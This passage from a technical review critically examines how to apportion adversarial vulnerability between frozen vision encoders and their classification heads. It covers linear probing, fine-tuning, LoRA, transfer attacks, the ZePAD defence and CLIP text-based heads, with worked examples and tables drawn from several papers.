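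The success rate measures how well the attack works, not how robust the encoder is, because even a good encoder will usually allow a head that is fragile around one picture. It is still worth checking before comparing a clean head with an adversarial one, because the two heads may produce scores of very different sizes, and an attack that works at one scale can stall at the other. An evaluator should therefore run the test twice, scaling the planted head's scores to match each head in turn.

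## Can the shifts in features and outputs show which part is to blame?

Exchanging heads is slow because each new head needs its own training run and its own attack. Çağatan and colleagues looked for a faster method. They attacked each model once, compared how far the features moved with how far the scores moved, and tried to infer whether the encoder or the head was more to blame.

### Two ratios

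They used the eight frozen ResNet50 encoders described earlier, with linear heads for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The attack was the one-step FGSM. Write $s$ for the scores of a clean picture $x$, and $s'$ for the scores of the attacked picture $x'$. The *direction ratio* compares how much the scores and the features turn, and the *magnitude ratio* compares how far they move:

$$D = \frac{\text{mean}\,[1-\cos(s, s')]}{\text{mean}\,[1-\cos(g(x), g(x'))]}, \qquad M = \frac{\text{mean}\,\|s-s'\|_2}{\text{mean}\,\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2}.$$

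Each mean runs over the test pictures. A value above 1 means that the scores changed more than the features did.

The first cat example, with heads A and B, gives a case small enough to work by hand. The attack moved the cat's features from (3, 1) to (2.6, 1.4), a distance of 0.566, and the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.9852. Head A can use the two features directly as its scores for "cat" and "dog", so both ratios are 1. Head B multiplies the second feature by 2.5, and its scores go from (3, 2.5) to (2.6, 3.5). These are 1.077 apart with a cosine similarity of 0.9720, so

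$$D = \frac{0.0280}{0.0148} \approx 1.9, \qquad M = \frac{1.077}{0.566} \approx 1.9.$$

Head A still predicts "cat" and head B predicts "dog", so in this case the higher ratios do belong to the fragile head.

### What the eight encoders showed

Each drop in the table is the share of clean accuracy that the attack removed. PGD uses the same budget as FGSM but takes 20 steps.

| Encoder | CIFAR-10 $D$ | CIFAR-10 $M$ | Drop, FGSM | Drop, PGD | ImageNet $D$ | ImageNet $M$ | Drop, FGSM |
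|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 2.7 | 3.1 | 64% | 63% | 0.9 | 9.4 | 40% |
| BYOL | 1.6 | 4.2 | 67% | 69% | 0.9 | 12.5 | 47% |
| DINO | 3.2 | 3.3 | 71% | 76% | 1.2 | 14.1 | 67% |
| MoCoV3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 65% | 63% | 0.7 | 10.9 | 43% |
| SimCLR | 1.5 | 1.9 | 58% | 74% | 1.0 | 7.7 | 65% |
| Supervised | 1.8 | 0.7 | 53% | 60% | 1.4 | 3.0 | 49% |
| SwAV | 3.1 | 3.0 | 79% | 78% | 1.2 | 17.4 | 67% |
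| VICReg | 2.7 | 3.1 | 64% | 63% | 0.9 | 9.3 | 40% |

On CIFAR-10, SwAV has a direction ratio of 3.1 and lost 79% of its accuracy under FGSM, while SimCLR has a ratio of 1.5 and lost 58%. Çağatan and colleagues report that the direction ratio correlates strongly with the drop in accuracy, with an R² between 0.56 and 0.85 (the share of the variation between encoders that a fitted model accounts for). They infer that unstable directions in the head are the main influence on robustness to FGSM, perhaps because a linear head has little capacity to compensate for adversarial noise.

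*Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, by Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, shows that the R² values come from fits that use both ratios together, so they overstate how much variation the direction ratio explains by itself. Fitting each ratio separately to the published figures gives lower values.

| Dataset | Both ratios | $D$ alone | $M$ alone |
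|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| ImageNet | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

On CIFAR-100, where the combined fit is best, the magnitude ratio does most of the work.

The fits also rest on only eight models. With eight points, two predictors unrelated to the drop would still explain 2/7 (29%) of its variation on average. Under the usual assumptions, they would match the ImageNet result about one time in eight and the CIFAR-100 result about one time in a hundred. The CIFAR-100 fit is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the ImageNet fit could be. Barlow Twins and VICReg have almost identical values throughout the table, so the effective number of models is closer to seven.

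The fitted slopes also differ between datasets. At a fixed magnitude ratio, an increase of 1 in the direction ratio goes with an extra drop of about 7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 33 on ImageNet. A direction ratio of 1.4 is at the lowest-risk end of the scale on one dataset and the highest-risk end on the other, so the same cut-off can't work for both.

### A caption that blames the opposite part

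The table that reports these ratios does have fixed cut-offs. Its caption labels values below 0.67 "Head dominant", values from 0.67 to 1.5 "Balanced" and values above 1.5 "Backbone dominant". The formulas imply the reverse, because the scores are in the numerator, so a high value means that the head amplified the shift in the features. High values are also read this way in the paper's text. As a result, the weakness of SwAV on CIFAR-10 is attributed to the head in the text but to the encoder in the caption.

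Heads A and B received identical features, and only B failed. Yet B's ratios of 1.9 would count as "Backbone dominant" under the caption's labels.

The labels are most likely swapped. Çağatan and colleagues use the same caption in the preprint and the conference version, and the supplement doesn't correct it. Anyone who relies on the table's labels without checking the formula will draw the wrong conclusion for seven of the eight encoders on CIFAR-10.

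Swapping the labels would still leave the cut-offs unreliable. On ImageNet, all eight direction ratios fall in the "Balanced" band, although the drops range from 40% to 67%. All eight magnitude ratios are above 1.5, so for every encoder the two ratios lead to different labels.

### Changing the ratios without changing the model

Like any raw feature distance, the magnitude ratio depends on the scale of the features, and it shrinks when they grow and $W$ compensates. The supervised encoder's low value on ImageNet (3.0, against 17.4 for SwAV) may therefore reflect the size of its features more than its head. Çağatan and colleagues suggest instead that the label-free encoders have higher values because they rely on normalised feature spaces, which could let the perturbation spread more strongly to the scores. Comparing raw magnitudes can't show which explanation is right.

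The direction ratio isn't affected by scale, but it changes if the head adds the same number to every score. Adding this number doesn't change any label or softmax probability, so FGSM would produce the same attacked picture. The table shows what these two harmless edits do to head A.

| Head | Clean scores | Attacked scores | $D$ | $M$ | Label after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (2.6, 1.4) | 1.0 | 1.0 | cat |
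| A, both scores doubled | (6, 2) | (5.2, 2.8) | 1.0 | 2.0 | cat |
| A, 1 subtracted from both scores | (2, 0) | (1.6, 0.4) | 2.0 | 1.0 | cat |
| B | (3, 2.5) | (2.6, 3.5) | 1.9 | 1.9 | dog |

Either edit gives the robust head a higher ratio than the fragile one. The offset may matter less in practice, because ordinary gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss doesn't change the average of the rows of $W$, and heads that start near zero will have similar offsets. An evaluator can remove the offset by subtracting the mean score before computing the cosine.

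The scale problem can also be fixed, by dividing each shift by the distance between the clean cat and the clean dog in the same space. If clean dogs have the features (1, 3), the attack moved the features by 20% of that distance, and the scores by 20% under both heads, so the corrected magnitude ratio is 1 for both A and B. But the heads differ in their feature margin, the distance from the clean cat's features to the boundary, which neither ratio includes. The margin is 1.41 for A and only 0.19 for B. The attack moved the features a little over half a unit towards each boundary, enough to cross B's but not A's.

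A ratio also doesn't show how large its two parts are. If an attack moved the cat's features all the way to (1, 3), no head could tell the attacked cat from a clean dog. This would be a complete representation failure, yet both ratios for head A would still be 1. Reporting the feature shift and the score shift separately would at least reveal such a case. It would also show whether the direction ratio predicts the drop merely because attacks that turn the scores further usually change more labels, whichever part is at fault.

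### Do the differences follow the head or the encoder?

Each encoder had only one linear head per dataset, fitted to that encoder's features. A high ratio therefore describes an encoder and its head together, and the experiment can't show how a different head on the same encoder would have done.

Another result in the same paper points towards the encoder. Çağatan and colleagues measured the average drop over many attacks, first on ImageNet and then on nine other datasets with new linear heads. The rank correlation between the two drops across the eight encoders was 0.93. If the differences between models came from quirks of particular heads, replacing the heads should have changed the ranking substantially, but it hardly changed.

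This doesn't completely rule out the heads as a source of the weakness. Some encoders may have features that cause ordinary training to produce a fragile head every time, even though a robust one exists. Adversarial training of the heads would test this, but the paper doesn't include it.

### What happens with more than one step

Çağatan and colleagues limit their conclusion to FGSM. They note that a single gradient step may emphasise instability in the head, and that iterative attacks could exploit the encoder's weaknesses differently. The full results in the supplement justify this caution.

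SimCLR and SwAV are the clearest example. On CIFAR-10, FGSM left SimCLR with 37.9% accuracy and SwAV with 19.4%. With 20 steps of PGD at the same budget, their accuracies were 23.5% and 21.0%. Most of the gap that the direction ratio seemed to explain therefore came from how well FGSM's single step worked on each model.

Across all eight encoders, the direction ratios measured under FGSM account for about 7% of the variation in the PGD accuracy drops, and both ratios together account for about 17%. With only eight encoders, two irrelevant predictors would account for more than that on average. Ratios measured under PGD might do better, but the paper doesn't report them. PGD also wasn't at full strength, since it left slightly more accuracy than single-step FGSM for four of the encoders.

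FGSM was an even weaker attack at a larger budget. When the budget rose from 0.25 to 1 on CIFAR-10, seven of the eight encoders kept more accuracy under FGSM, with SimCLR rising from 37.9% to 59.9%, so the single step must have overshot. PGD at the larger budget left no encoder with more than 0.03% accuracy. The supplement gives no unit for the budgets, but they are probably in levels out of 255, since undefended encoders would hardly keep 25% to 42% of ImageNet pictures correct under PGD if 0.25 meant that each colour value could move by a quarter of its full range.

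After fine-tuning, the link between the ratios and the drop weakens even under FGSM.

### Do similar drops in segmentation point to the head?

For segmentation, Çağatan and colleagues put DeepLabV3+, a standard multi-layer segmentation head, on each frozen encoder and averaged the results over seven attacks. The overlap fell by 73% to 78% on PASCAL VOC, as given earlier, and by 74% to 84% on CityScapes, a set of street scenes. Because the drops were so similar across encoders, Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the attacks mainly target the segmentation modules and not the encoders.

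Similar drops would also occur if all the encoders were about equally weak, which is to be expected because none of the eight had undergone adversarial training. Attacks on the features alone can also destroy segmentation. Kowalczuk and colleagues used one to reduce DINOv2's overlap on PASCAL VOC from 83% to 0% with only a linear layer as the head.

The averages also make the encoders look more alike than they are. The table gives the overlap that remained on PASCAL VOC under each attack. Clean scores ranged from 74.2% to 77.9%.

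| Attack | Supervised encoder | Best encoder |
|---|---|---|
| DAG | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| Alma | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| FMN | 4.2% | 8.9% |
| DDN | 3.0% | 11.1% |
| PGD | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| FGSM | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Asma | 69.8% | 76.7% |

DAG and Alma destroyed the segmentation for every encoder, and Asma barely affected it for any, so these three attacks add almost nothing to the comparison except to narrow the gaps between the encoders' average scores. Under DDN, the best encoder kept nearly four times as much overlap as the supervised one. The supervised encoder had the lowest score under all seven attacks, tying with DINO under DAG. Its clean score was also the lowest, but only by 1.4 to 3.7 points, too little to explain the gaps under DDN and FGSM.

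The differences in detection are larger still. On INRIA Person, a dataset for detecting people in photographs, every encoder had the same type of detector, Faster R-CNN. The detection scores with SimCLR and DINO were both close to 88 on clean pictures, but under the BIM attack they fell to 6.8 with SimCLR and 54.9 with DINO. On COCO, which has many kinds of object, the average drop ranged from 50% for Barlow Twins to 67% for the supervised encoder.

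Çağatan and colleagues conclude that the choice of encoder matters less than the overall design of the model in such tasks. They may be right, but they used one segmentation design and one detector design throughout. Only the encoder and the weights fitted to it in training varied, so the results can't show how much a different design would have helped.

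## What is left of the separation once the encoder is fine-tuned?

Linear probing leaves the encoder frozen, so a measurement on the released encoder also describes the finished model. Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so a certificate or sensitivity score for the released encoder $g_0$ may be quite wrong for the fine-tuned encoder $g_1$.

The fine-tuned model still has an encoder and a head. An evaluator can freeze the encoder $g_1$, attack its features and fit new heads to it, as with any other encoder. It is much harder to tell which part caused a change in robustness during training.

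Take the better encoder from the two-feature example with the head (0, 1), whose robust accuracy is 0%. Training could change the head to (1, 0). It could also leave the head alone and change the encoder so that it swaps its two features. Either way, the model's score becomes the old first feature, and robust accuracy rises to 100%. The two finished models give every picture the same score, so no task attack can distinguish them. More generally, for any invertible matrix $Q$,

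$$W g(x) = (W Q^{-1})\,(Q\, g(x)),$$

and training can reach the same model by changing either factor.

The head also affects how the encoder changes during fine-tuning. The gradient reaches the encoder through $W$, so every update to the encoder depends on the current head. A random head at the start of training can push the encoder in directions largely unrelated to the task. Kumar and colleagues therefore proposed fitting a linear head first and then fine-tuning everything.

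### A robust encoder after clean fine-tuning

Nern and colleagues compared these procedures on their two adversarially trained encoders, adapting them with only clean images. The table gives robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, with the resulting encoder's sensitivity score in brackets. The budgets are again 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder.

| Encoder trained on | New task | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Probing, then fine-tuning |
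|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 42.2% (0.98) | 3.9% (8.93) | 1.4% (6.44) |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 56.2% (2.11) | 40% (6.68) | 36% (4.27) |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 56.8% (1.05) | 7.5% (6.86) | 27.1% (3.02) |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.8% (15.7) | 38.4% (12.6) | 44.5% (9.8) |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 0% (53.2) | 63.5% (9.0) | 73.9% (5.1) |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 85.3% (2.7) | 85.8% (3.8) | 85.9% (3.9) |

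Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy in all six cases, for example from 70.9% to 94.2% with the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10. In that case it also eliminated nearly all the robustness. By contrast, full fine-tuning more than doubled robust accuracy with the ImageNet encoder on CIFAR-10.

Nern and colleagues found no link between the released encoder's score and robustness after fine-tuning. They suggest that a high score may instead indicate when fine-tuning will preserve more robustness than probing. The two cases with high scores show the large gains, but both involve the same encoder and small images enlarged to fit it. The smaller attack budget could also explain the reversal, since ordinary training may leave some resistance at 1/255 but almost none at 8/255. Attacking the fine-tuned CIFAR-100 models at 1/255 would help separate these explanations.

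The theorem that limits the rise in loss still applies after fine-tuning, but only with the fine-tuned encoder's score. In the first row, the attack raised the loss of the fully fine-tuned model by 8.7. The longest row of its head has length 1.31, so the new score of 8.93 gives a limit of $2 \times 1.31 \times 8.93$, or about 23. The released encoder's score of 0.98 would give 2.6, which is not a valid limit because it is less than a third of the actual rise.

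In the runs that probe first, the loss of robustness seems to come from the encoder. On CIFAR-10, the longest row of the CIFAR-100 encoder's head had a length of 4.40 after probing and 4.42 after the fine-tuning that followed, while the encoder's score rose more than sixfold. However, the head's boundaries can turn without its rows changing length. A more direct test would be to attack the fine-tuned encoder combined with the head from before fine-tuning. If that combination is as fragile as the finished model, the change in the encoder was enough to cause the loss.

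Comparing the scores of the two fine-tuned models in that row is less reliable. The fully fine-tuned encoder has the higher score, but it also has a much smaller head and slightly better robust accuracy. Fine-tuning may just have rescaled the features.

### Does an encoder keep its rank?

Even if fine-tuning changes every encoder, the more robust ones might stay ahead. Çağatan and colleagues tested this on their eight ResNet50 encoders with two families of attack. Most attacks in this field compute a separate change for each image. A *universal perturbation* is a single change that the attacker adds to every image, chosen to do the most damage on average:

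$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_k+\delta),\, y_k\big).$$

The same $\delta$ has to work on pictures of cats, cars and aeroplanes. At equal budgets, a perfect per-image attack does at least as much harm, because the universal perturbation is among its options.

For each family, Çağatan and colleagues compared the drop in accuracy on ImageNet with the average drop on other recognition datasets.

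| | Per-image, probed | Per-image, fine-tuned | Universal, probed | Universal, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the ImageNet drop | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Linear correlation with the ImageNet drop | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Average drop | 60% | 49% | 49% | 43% |

After fine-tuning, an encoder's vulnerability to per-image attacks on ImageNet hardly predicts its vulnerability on a new task, but its vulnerability to universal perturbations still does. The per-image correlation is 0.12, but with only eight encoders, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a moderate link could remain. The gap between the label-free encoders and the supervised one also narrowed after fine-tuning, and smaller differences are harder to rank consistently.

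The result for universal perturbations is firmer. Çağatan and colleagues think that vulnerability to them comes from the network's architecture and how it learns. All eight encoders here share an architecture, so it can't explain their ranking. The differences must come from pretraining, and they apparently survive fine-tuning. A plausible reason is that a universal perturbation has to exploit something the network does with almost every image, and fine-tuning may change such general behaviour less than the response to any particular image.

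Training the encoder on the new task didn't always help. In segmentation on PASCAL VOC, frozen encoders generally did slightly better under attack than fine-tuned ones. In person detection, fine-tuning lowered the average drop from 76% to 72% for SwAV but raised it from 79% to 89% for the supervised encoder.

The ratios of score shift to feature shift also stop being useful after fine-tuning. The fits that predicted the drop under FGSM had an R² of only 0.05 to 0.52, compared with at least 0.56 before. In the published figures for fine-tuned models, the direction ratio alone accounts for about 5% of the variation on CIFAR-10 and 3% on CIFAR-100. The better fit, on CIFAR-10, comes almost entirely from the magnitude ratio, but a higher magnitude ratio now goes with a smaller drop instead of the larger one seen among probed models.

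SwAV, for example, lost 79% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 when probed and 17% after fine-tuning, although its direction ratio was still 1.7. Çağatan and colleagues infer that fine-tuning lets the head keep its predictions stable even when the features change direction. Fine-tuning also changed the encoder, so the improvement could equally have come from the encoder.

### Attacks made on the released encoder

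An attacker may have the public encoder but not a company's adapted version. Pulfer and colleagues tested how well attacks on three public encoders carry over to adapted versions. They adapted each encoder to ImageNet in two ways, full fine-tuning and *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA).

Low-rank adaptation freezes a weight matrix $U$ and trains a correction to it:

$$U \;\to\; U + BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. Pulfer and colleagues used $r = 8$ and corrected the matrices that produce the queries and values in the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the image. With 768 features, $U$ has 589,824 entries, while $B$ and $A$ together have 12,288, or about 2% as many. The developer trains these and the head, and leaves everything else as released.

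The table gives accuracy on Imagenette for images that Pulfer and colleagues crafted on the released encoder. The task attack also used the head trained on that encoder.

| Encoder | Attack | Released encoder | Low-rank adaptation | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Representation | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | Representation | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | Representation | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |
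| DINOv2 | Task | 4.4% | 5.0% | 92.0% |
| MAE | Task | 5.9% | 6.1% | 77.1% |
| MSN | Task | 5.1% | 6.0% | 75.7% |

Low-rank adaptation offers little protection. An attacker who knows only the public DINOv2 can still reduce the adapted model's accuracy to 10.4%. For this threat, a representation attack on the pretrained encoder $g_0$ is still informative about the fine-tuned encoder $g_1$.

The 92.4% after full fine-tuning shows that the old adversarial images no longer work on the new model. Nobody optimised an attack against the new model, so the figure is not evidence that it is robust. An attacker who obtains the new weights can search for new adversarial images, and such searches often succeed. The fine-tuned ResNet50 encoders still lost 49% of their accuracy on average when Çağatan and colleagues attacked them image by image.

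The amount of training matters too. Full fine-tuning on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images can move the weights a long way. A developer who fine-tunes briefly on a few thousand images may end up with an encoder much closer to the public one, on which the old attacks could still work.

### How the starting encoder and the starting head affect adversarial fine-tuning

Adversarial fine-tuning extends adversarial training of a linear head by also updating encoder weights. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, varied the starting weights of both the encoder and the head. They compared full fine-tuning, linear probing, low-rank adaptation and three other methods that train few weights: adapters (small extra layers), bias terms alone, and prompts (extra learned vectors added to the input of each layer).

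The starting encoder made the larger difference. Hua and colleagues started from either an ordinary ImageNet encoder or an adversarially trained one, then trained on images attacked at 8/255. From the ordinary encoder, linear probing reached less than 5% robust accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, which has 256 kinds of object. None of the methods that train few weights exceeded 20% on Caltech-256. Starting from CLIP, which was trained on far more images but no attacked ones, didn't fix this. Every method did much better from the robust encoder. Training few weights therefore doesn't seem to repair a fragile encoder, even when the training images are adversarial.

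Hua and colleagues repeated the training with clean images, again starting from the robust encoder, to measure how much robustness each method inherits. On Caltech-256 with a Swin encoder, they attribute only 13% of linear probing's final robustness to the adversarial training of the head, and the rest to pretraining. For full fine-tuning, they attribute 99% to adversarial training, because clean fine-tuning of all the weights had erased nearly all the robustness inherited from the encoder, much as in Nern and colleagues' first row.

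The starting head matters because it affects the encoder. Hua and colleagues first trained a linear head adversarially on the frozen robust encoder, then started fine-tuning from that head instead of a random one. This raised clean accuracy by an average of 3.88 points and robust accuracy by 2.44 across four methods and five datasets. One table caption swaps these two figures. Most of the gain came from full fine-tuning. The table gives the robust accuracy of full fine-tuning under 10-step PGD at 8/255, alongside that of the adversarially trained linear probe.

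| Dataset | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning, random head | Full fine-tuning, robust head |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37.30% | 59.12% | 60.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.46% | 35.62% | 37.38% |
| Caltech-256 | 54.47% | 49.13% | 55.42% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 24.56% | 31.55% | 32.03% |
| Stanford Dogs | 45.45% | 24.79% | 45.57% |

On Stanford Dogs, where the robust head brought a gain of nearly 21 points, the fine-tuned model is almost indistinguishable from the linear probe it started from. Both have a clean accuracy of 91.55%, and their robust accuracies under AutoAttack are identical at two budgets. Fine-tuning apparently changed almost nothing, perhaps because Hua and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on validation images. The robust head helped on this dataset by making it unnecessary to change the encoder. On the other four datasets, the average gain from the robust head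 was about 2.6 points.

Starting from a robust head sometimes lowers robust accuracy. On CUB-200, it did so by 1.5 to 4.2 points for adapters, low-rank adaptation and bias training. Where a robust head helps, its robustness may explain only part of the benefit. On Caltech-256, full fine-tuning reached 52.85% from a head trained on clean images, so 3.7 points of the gain come from starting with a trained head and another 2.6 from training that head adversarially.

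Hua and colleagues also looked for a way to predict, with little compute, when adversarial probing would beat adversarial full fine-tuning. They compared the relative difference in clean accuracy between ordinary probing and ordinary fine-tuning with the relative difference in robust accuracy between the adversarial versions. Across 51 models, the correlation was 0.896. If a clean linear probe does about as well as clean fine-tuning, the pretrained features already suit the task, and freezing them preserves their robustness. But the 51 models cover only five datasets, so they provide less evidence than 51 independent results would.

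Inherited robustness also has a limited range. The robust encoder was trained on attacks of 4/255. On Stanford Dogs, the linear probe kept 73.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget, compared with 68.5% for adapters with a randomly initialized head. At 8/255 the order reversed, with 30.9% for the probe and 36.3% for the adapters. The adapters were trained together with the head on attacks of 8/255 and could change how the encoder responded to them, while the probe could only use the encoder's existing features.

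### Robustness rises and then falls during training

Most comparisons test only the finished model. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) attacked models repeatedly during fine-tuning, at first every 50 training steps. They adapted an ordinary ViT-Base encoder to five datasets by seven methods, training on clean images, and attacked with 15 steps of PGD at 1/255.

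On Caltech-256, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% at around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end. Li and colleagues suggest that the models first learn to use the pretrained features and later pick up details that predict the label but are easy to disturb. They report that robust accuracy rose early and later declined under all the methods, including linear probing. Linear probing leaves the encoder unchanged, so a decline there must come from the head, which may also cause some of the decline under other methods.

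Li and colleagues compared methods by plotting each checkpoint's clean accuracy against its robust accuracy, keeping the checkpoints that no other beat on both, and measuring the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means a better trade-off between the two accuracies.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias terms only (BitFit) | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
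| Adapters | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Low-rank adaptation | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Compressed adapters (Compacter) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Rescaled activations (IA3) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Li and colleagues conclude that bias training suits simple tasks and that Compacter, which works around the attention layers, suits complex ones. The evidence for the second claim is weak, because Compacter leads bias training by only 0.01 on each of the three harder datasets. They also write that Compacter's area is 57.5% above average on Caltech-256, but in their table that figure is for Stanford Dogs, and the Caltech-256 figure is 24%.

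Their theoretical argument is weaker still. In a simple linear model with $d$ frozen weights and $k$ trainable ones, 99% accuracy requires each weakly informative feature to have a strength of at least $2.33/\sqrt{k+d}$. More trainable weights let the model rely on weaker features, which are easier to attack. But even full fine-tuning, with $k = d$, lowers the required strength by only 29%. The model also implies that linear probing should do well, but probing has the smallest area on three of the five datasets, although its low clean accuracy also reduces the area.

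On Caltech-256, resistance to a direct attack rises and then falls under both low-rank adaptation and full fine-tuning, so both end with little of it, even at this small budget. Under Pulfer and colleagues' transferred attacks, the two methods looked completely different.

### A defence against attackers who have only the public encoder

Lei and colleagues built ZePAD (February 2026) to defend against attacks that need only the released encoder and should transfer even to fine-tuned classifiers. The defender can't influence the pretraining and doesn't know its data, but has the released weights and full control over adaptation. The defender aims to tune once, keep clean accuracy, and resist these attacks on many tasks.

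Earlier defences gained robustness but lost clean accuracy. Lei and colleagues cite Gen-AF, which raised robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. ZePAD uses three encoders to avoid this drop in clean accuracy. Two are public encoders trained by different methods, in the hope that one attack won't fool both. The defender fine-tunes them with a loss that promotes correct classification of attacked images and keeps the distances between attacked images similar to those between clean ones. The defender trains the third encoder locally on clean images alone. Each encoder has its own head, and the system weights the heads' predictions by confidence.

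Clean accuracy mostly held up or improved. Averaged over 11 encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, it went from 93.34% to 93.57% on CIFAR-10, from 82.63% to 82.51% on STL10, and from 66.41% to 94.59% on SVHN. The "zero sacrifice" of the title holds only on average, since one encoder lost 3.83 points on CIFAR-10. The large gain on SVHN may come largely from the extra encoder trained on local data. Lei and colleagues report robustness gains of up to 73.86% in the abstract and 73.05% in their list of contributions. These are best cases, so a developer can't use them to predict a typical gain.

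A gain under this threat model also doesn't show that the encoder was repaired, because ZePAD changes the encoders, the heads and the rule that combines them, and the attacker has none of the tuned weights. The rule also makes the answer depend on the heads in a way that a single classifier's answer doesn't. If confidence is the usual softmax probability, multiplying one head's weights by 10 raises that head's confidence without changing its label, but may change the combined answer. To find the complete system's robust accuracy, an evaluator would have to attack all of it, with access to all three branches.

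### Which measurements to repeat

What an evaluator can reuse depends on whether the encoder's weights changed at all.

| Measurement | Encoder frozen | Encoder changed, fully or by low-rank adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Feature shift, sensitivity score | Reuse for the same pictures and budget | Measure on the tuned encoder |
| Encoder certificate | Reuse for the same pictures and budget | Compute again |
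| Feature margin | Compute for the new head | Compute for the new head on the tuned features |
| Task attack | Run on the complete model | Run on the complete model |
| Exchange of heads | Fit several heads to the released encoder | Freeze the tuned encoder and fit several heads to it |
| Attack crafted on the released encoder | Already covered by the representation attack | Run as a separate test of transfer |

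When comparing the encoder before and after tuning, the evaluator should divide each feature shift by a typical distance between the features of clean pictures. With low-rank adaptation, setting $BA$ to zero restores the released encoder exactly, so the evaluator can take both measurements with one copy of the model.

The repeated tests should use the checkpoint that the developer will deploy, since robustness can fall late in training.

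## How does the distinction apply when the head is made of text or is a language model?

All the heads discussed so far have weights that someone trained for the task. CLIP makes a head out of words instead. It consists of an image encoder $g$ and a text encoder $\psi$, and *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how the two learn together to predict which pictures and texts belong together. To sort pictures into classes, a user writes one text $t_k$ per class, such as "A photo of a cat", and the model picks the class with the highest score

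$$f_k(x) = \cos\big(g(x),\, \psi(t_k)\big).$$

Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because it needs no labelled pictures from the new task.

The length of $g(x)$ changes every score by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which score is highest. The label is therefore the same as that of a linear head in which row $k$ of $W$ is $\psi(t_k)$ scaled to length 1. The CLIP paper also describes the text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier. The feature margin and the exchange of heads work as before, except that an evaluator can make a new head by rewording the texts, without any training.

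### Changing the head by rewording it

In the two-feature example, the head (1, 0) was fully robust on the better encoder, and the head (0, 1) was not robust at all. Two pairs of texts for "cat" and "dog" could reproduce these heads. A pair with the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8) has the difference (1.2, 0), which points the same way as (1, 0) and so gives the same labels. A pair with the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) has the difference (0, 1.2), which matches (0, 1) in the same way.

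Text can produce only some of the possible linear heads, so an ordinary trained head may still fix a failure that no rewording fixes.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, tested how well an attack still works when the text is reworded. They altered pictures from six ImageNet animal classes to make them less similar to "A photo of a" plus the class name. Similarity to that text fell for every picture, but similarity to longer descriptions written by a language model fell for only 64.8% of them. On a third measure, which also crops the picture, similarity fell for 28.6%, so that figure doesn't reflect the change in text alone.

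This doesn't show that longer descriptions make a head robust, because the attack targeted the old text, not the new one. A drop in similarity also doesn't necessarily produce a wrong label, since the label depends on the other classes' scores too.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the image encoder on attacks that lower the average similarity to many descriptions of the class. They report that, on average over 15 new datasets, robust accuracy is at least 3.85% higher than with earlier methods. But the average of several cosine similarities equals the dot product of the scaled image vector with the average of the scaled text vectors, so the training still uses one row per class, though that row is less tied to a particular phrase.

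A developer can also leave both encoders frozen and train the text prompt, replacing the words around the class name with learned vectors. *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2023) fits these vectors to stored features from attacked images. This avoids rerunning the image encoder, but the stored attacks stay fixed as the head changes. A related method, APT, uses adversarial training to tune the prompt. According to *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026), APT improves robustness on the classes seen in training but overfits to them.

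The robustness gains from the text side seem modest. *MoAPT* (2025) reports that a mixture of learned prompts raises robust accuracy over its baseline by an average of 2.16% under PGD and 1.58% under AutoAttack across 11 datasets. Adversarial training of a linear head gained about as much on the contrastive encoders compared earlier.

Class texts can also cause trouble as training targets. *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* trains an image model to match them and traces poor early results to text vectors that were too similar to one another. A short calculation shows why this matters. If training puts each picture's features exactly on its class's unit-length text vector, and two of these vectors have cosine similarity $c$, the feature margin is half the distance between them:

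$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{2-2c}.$$

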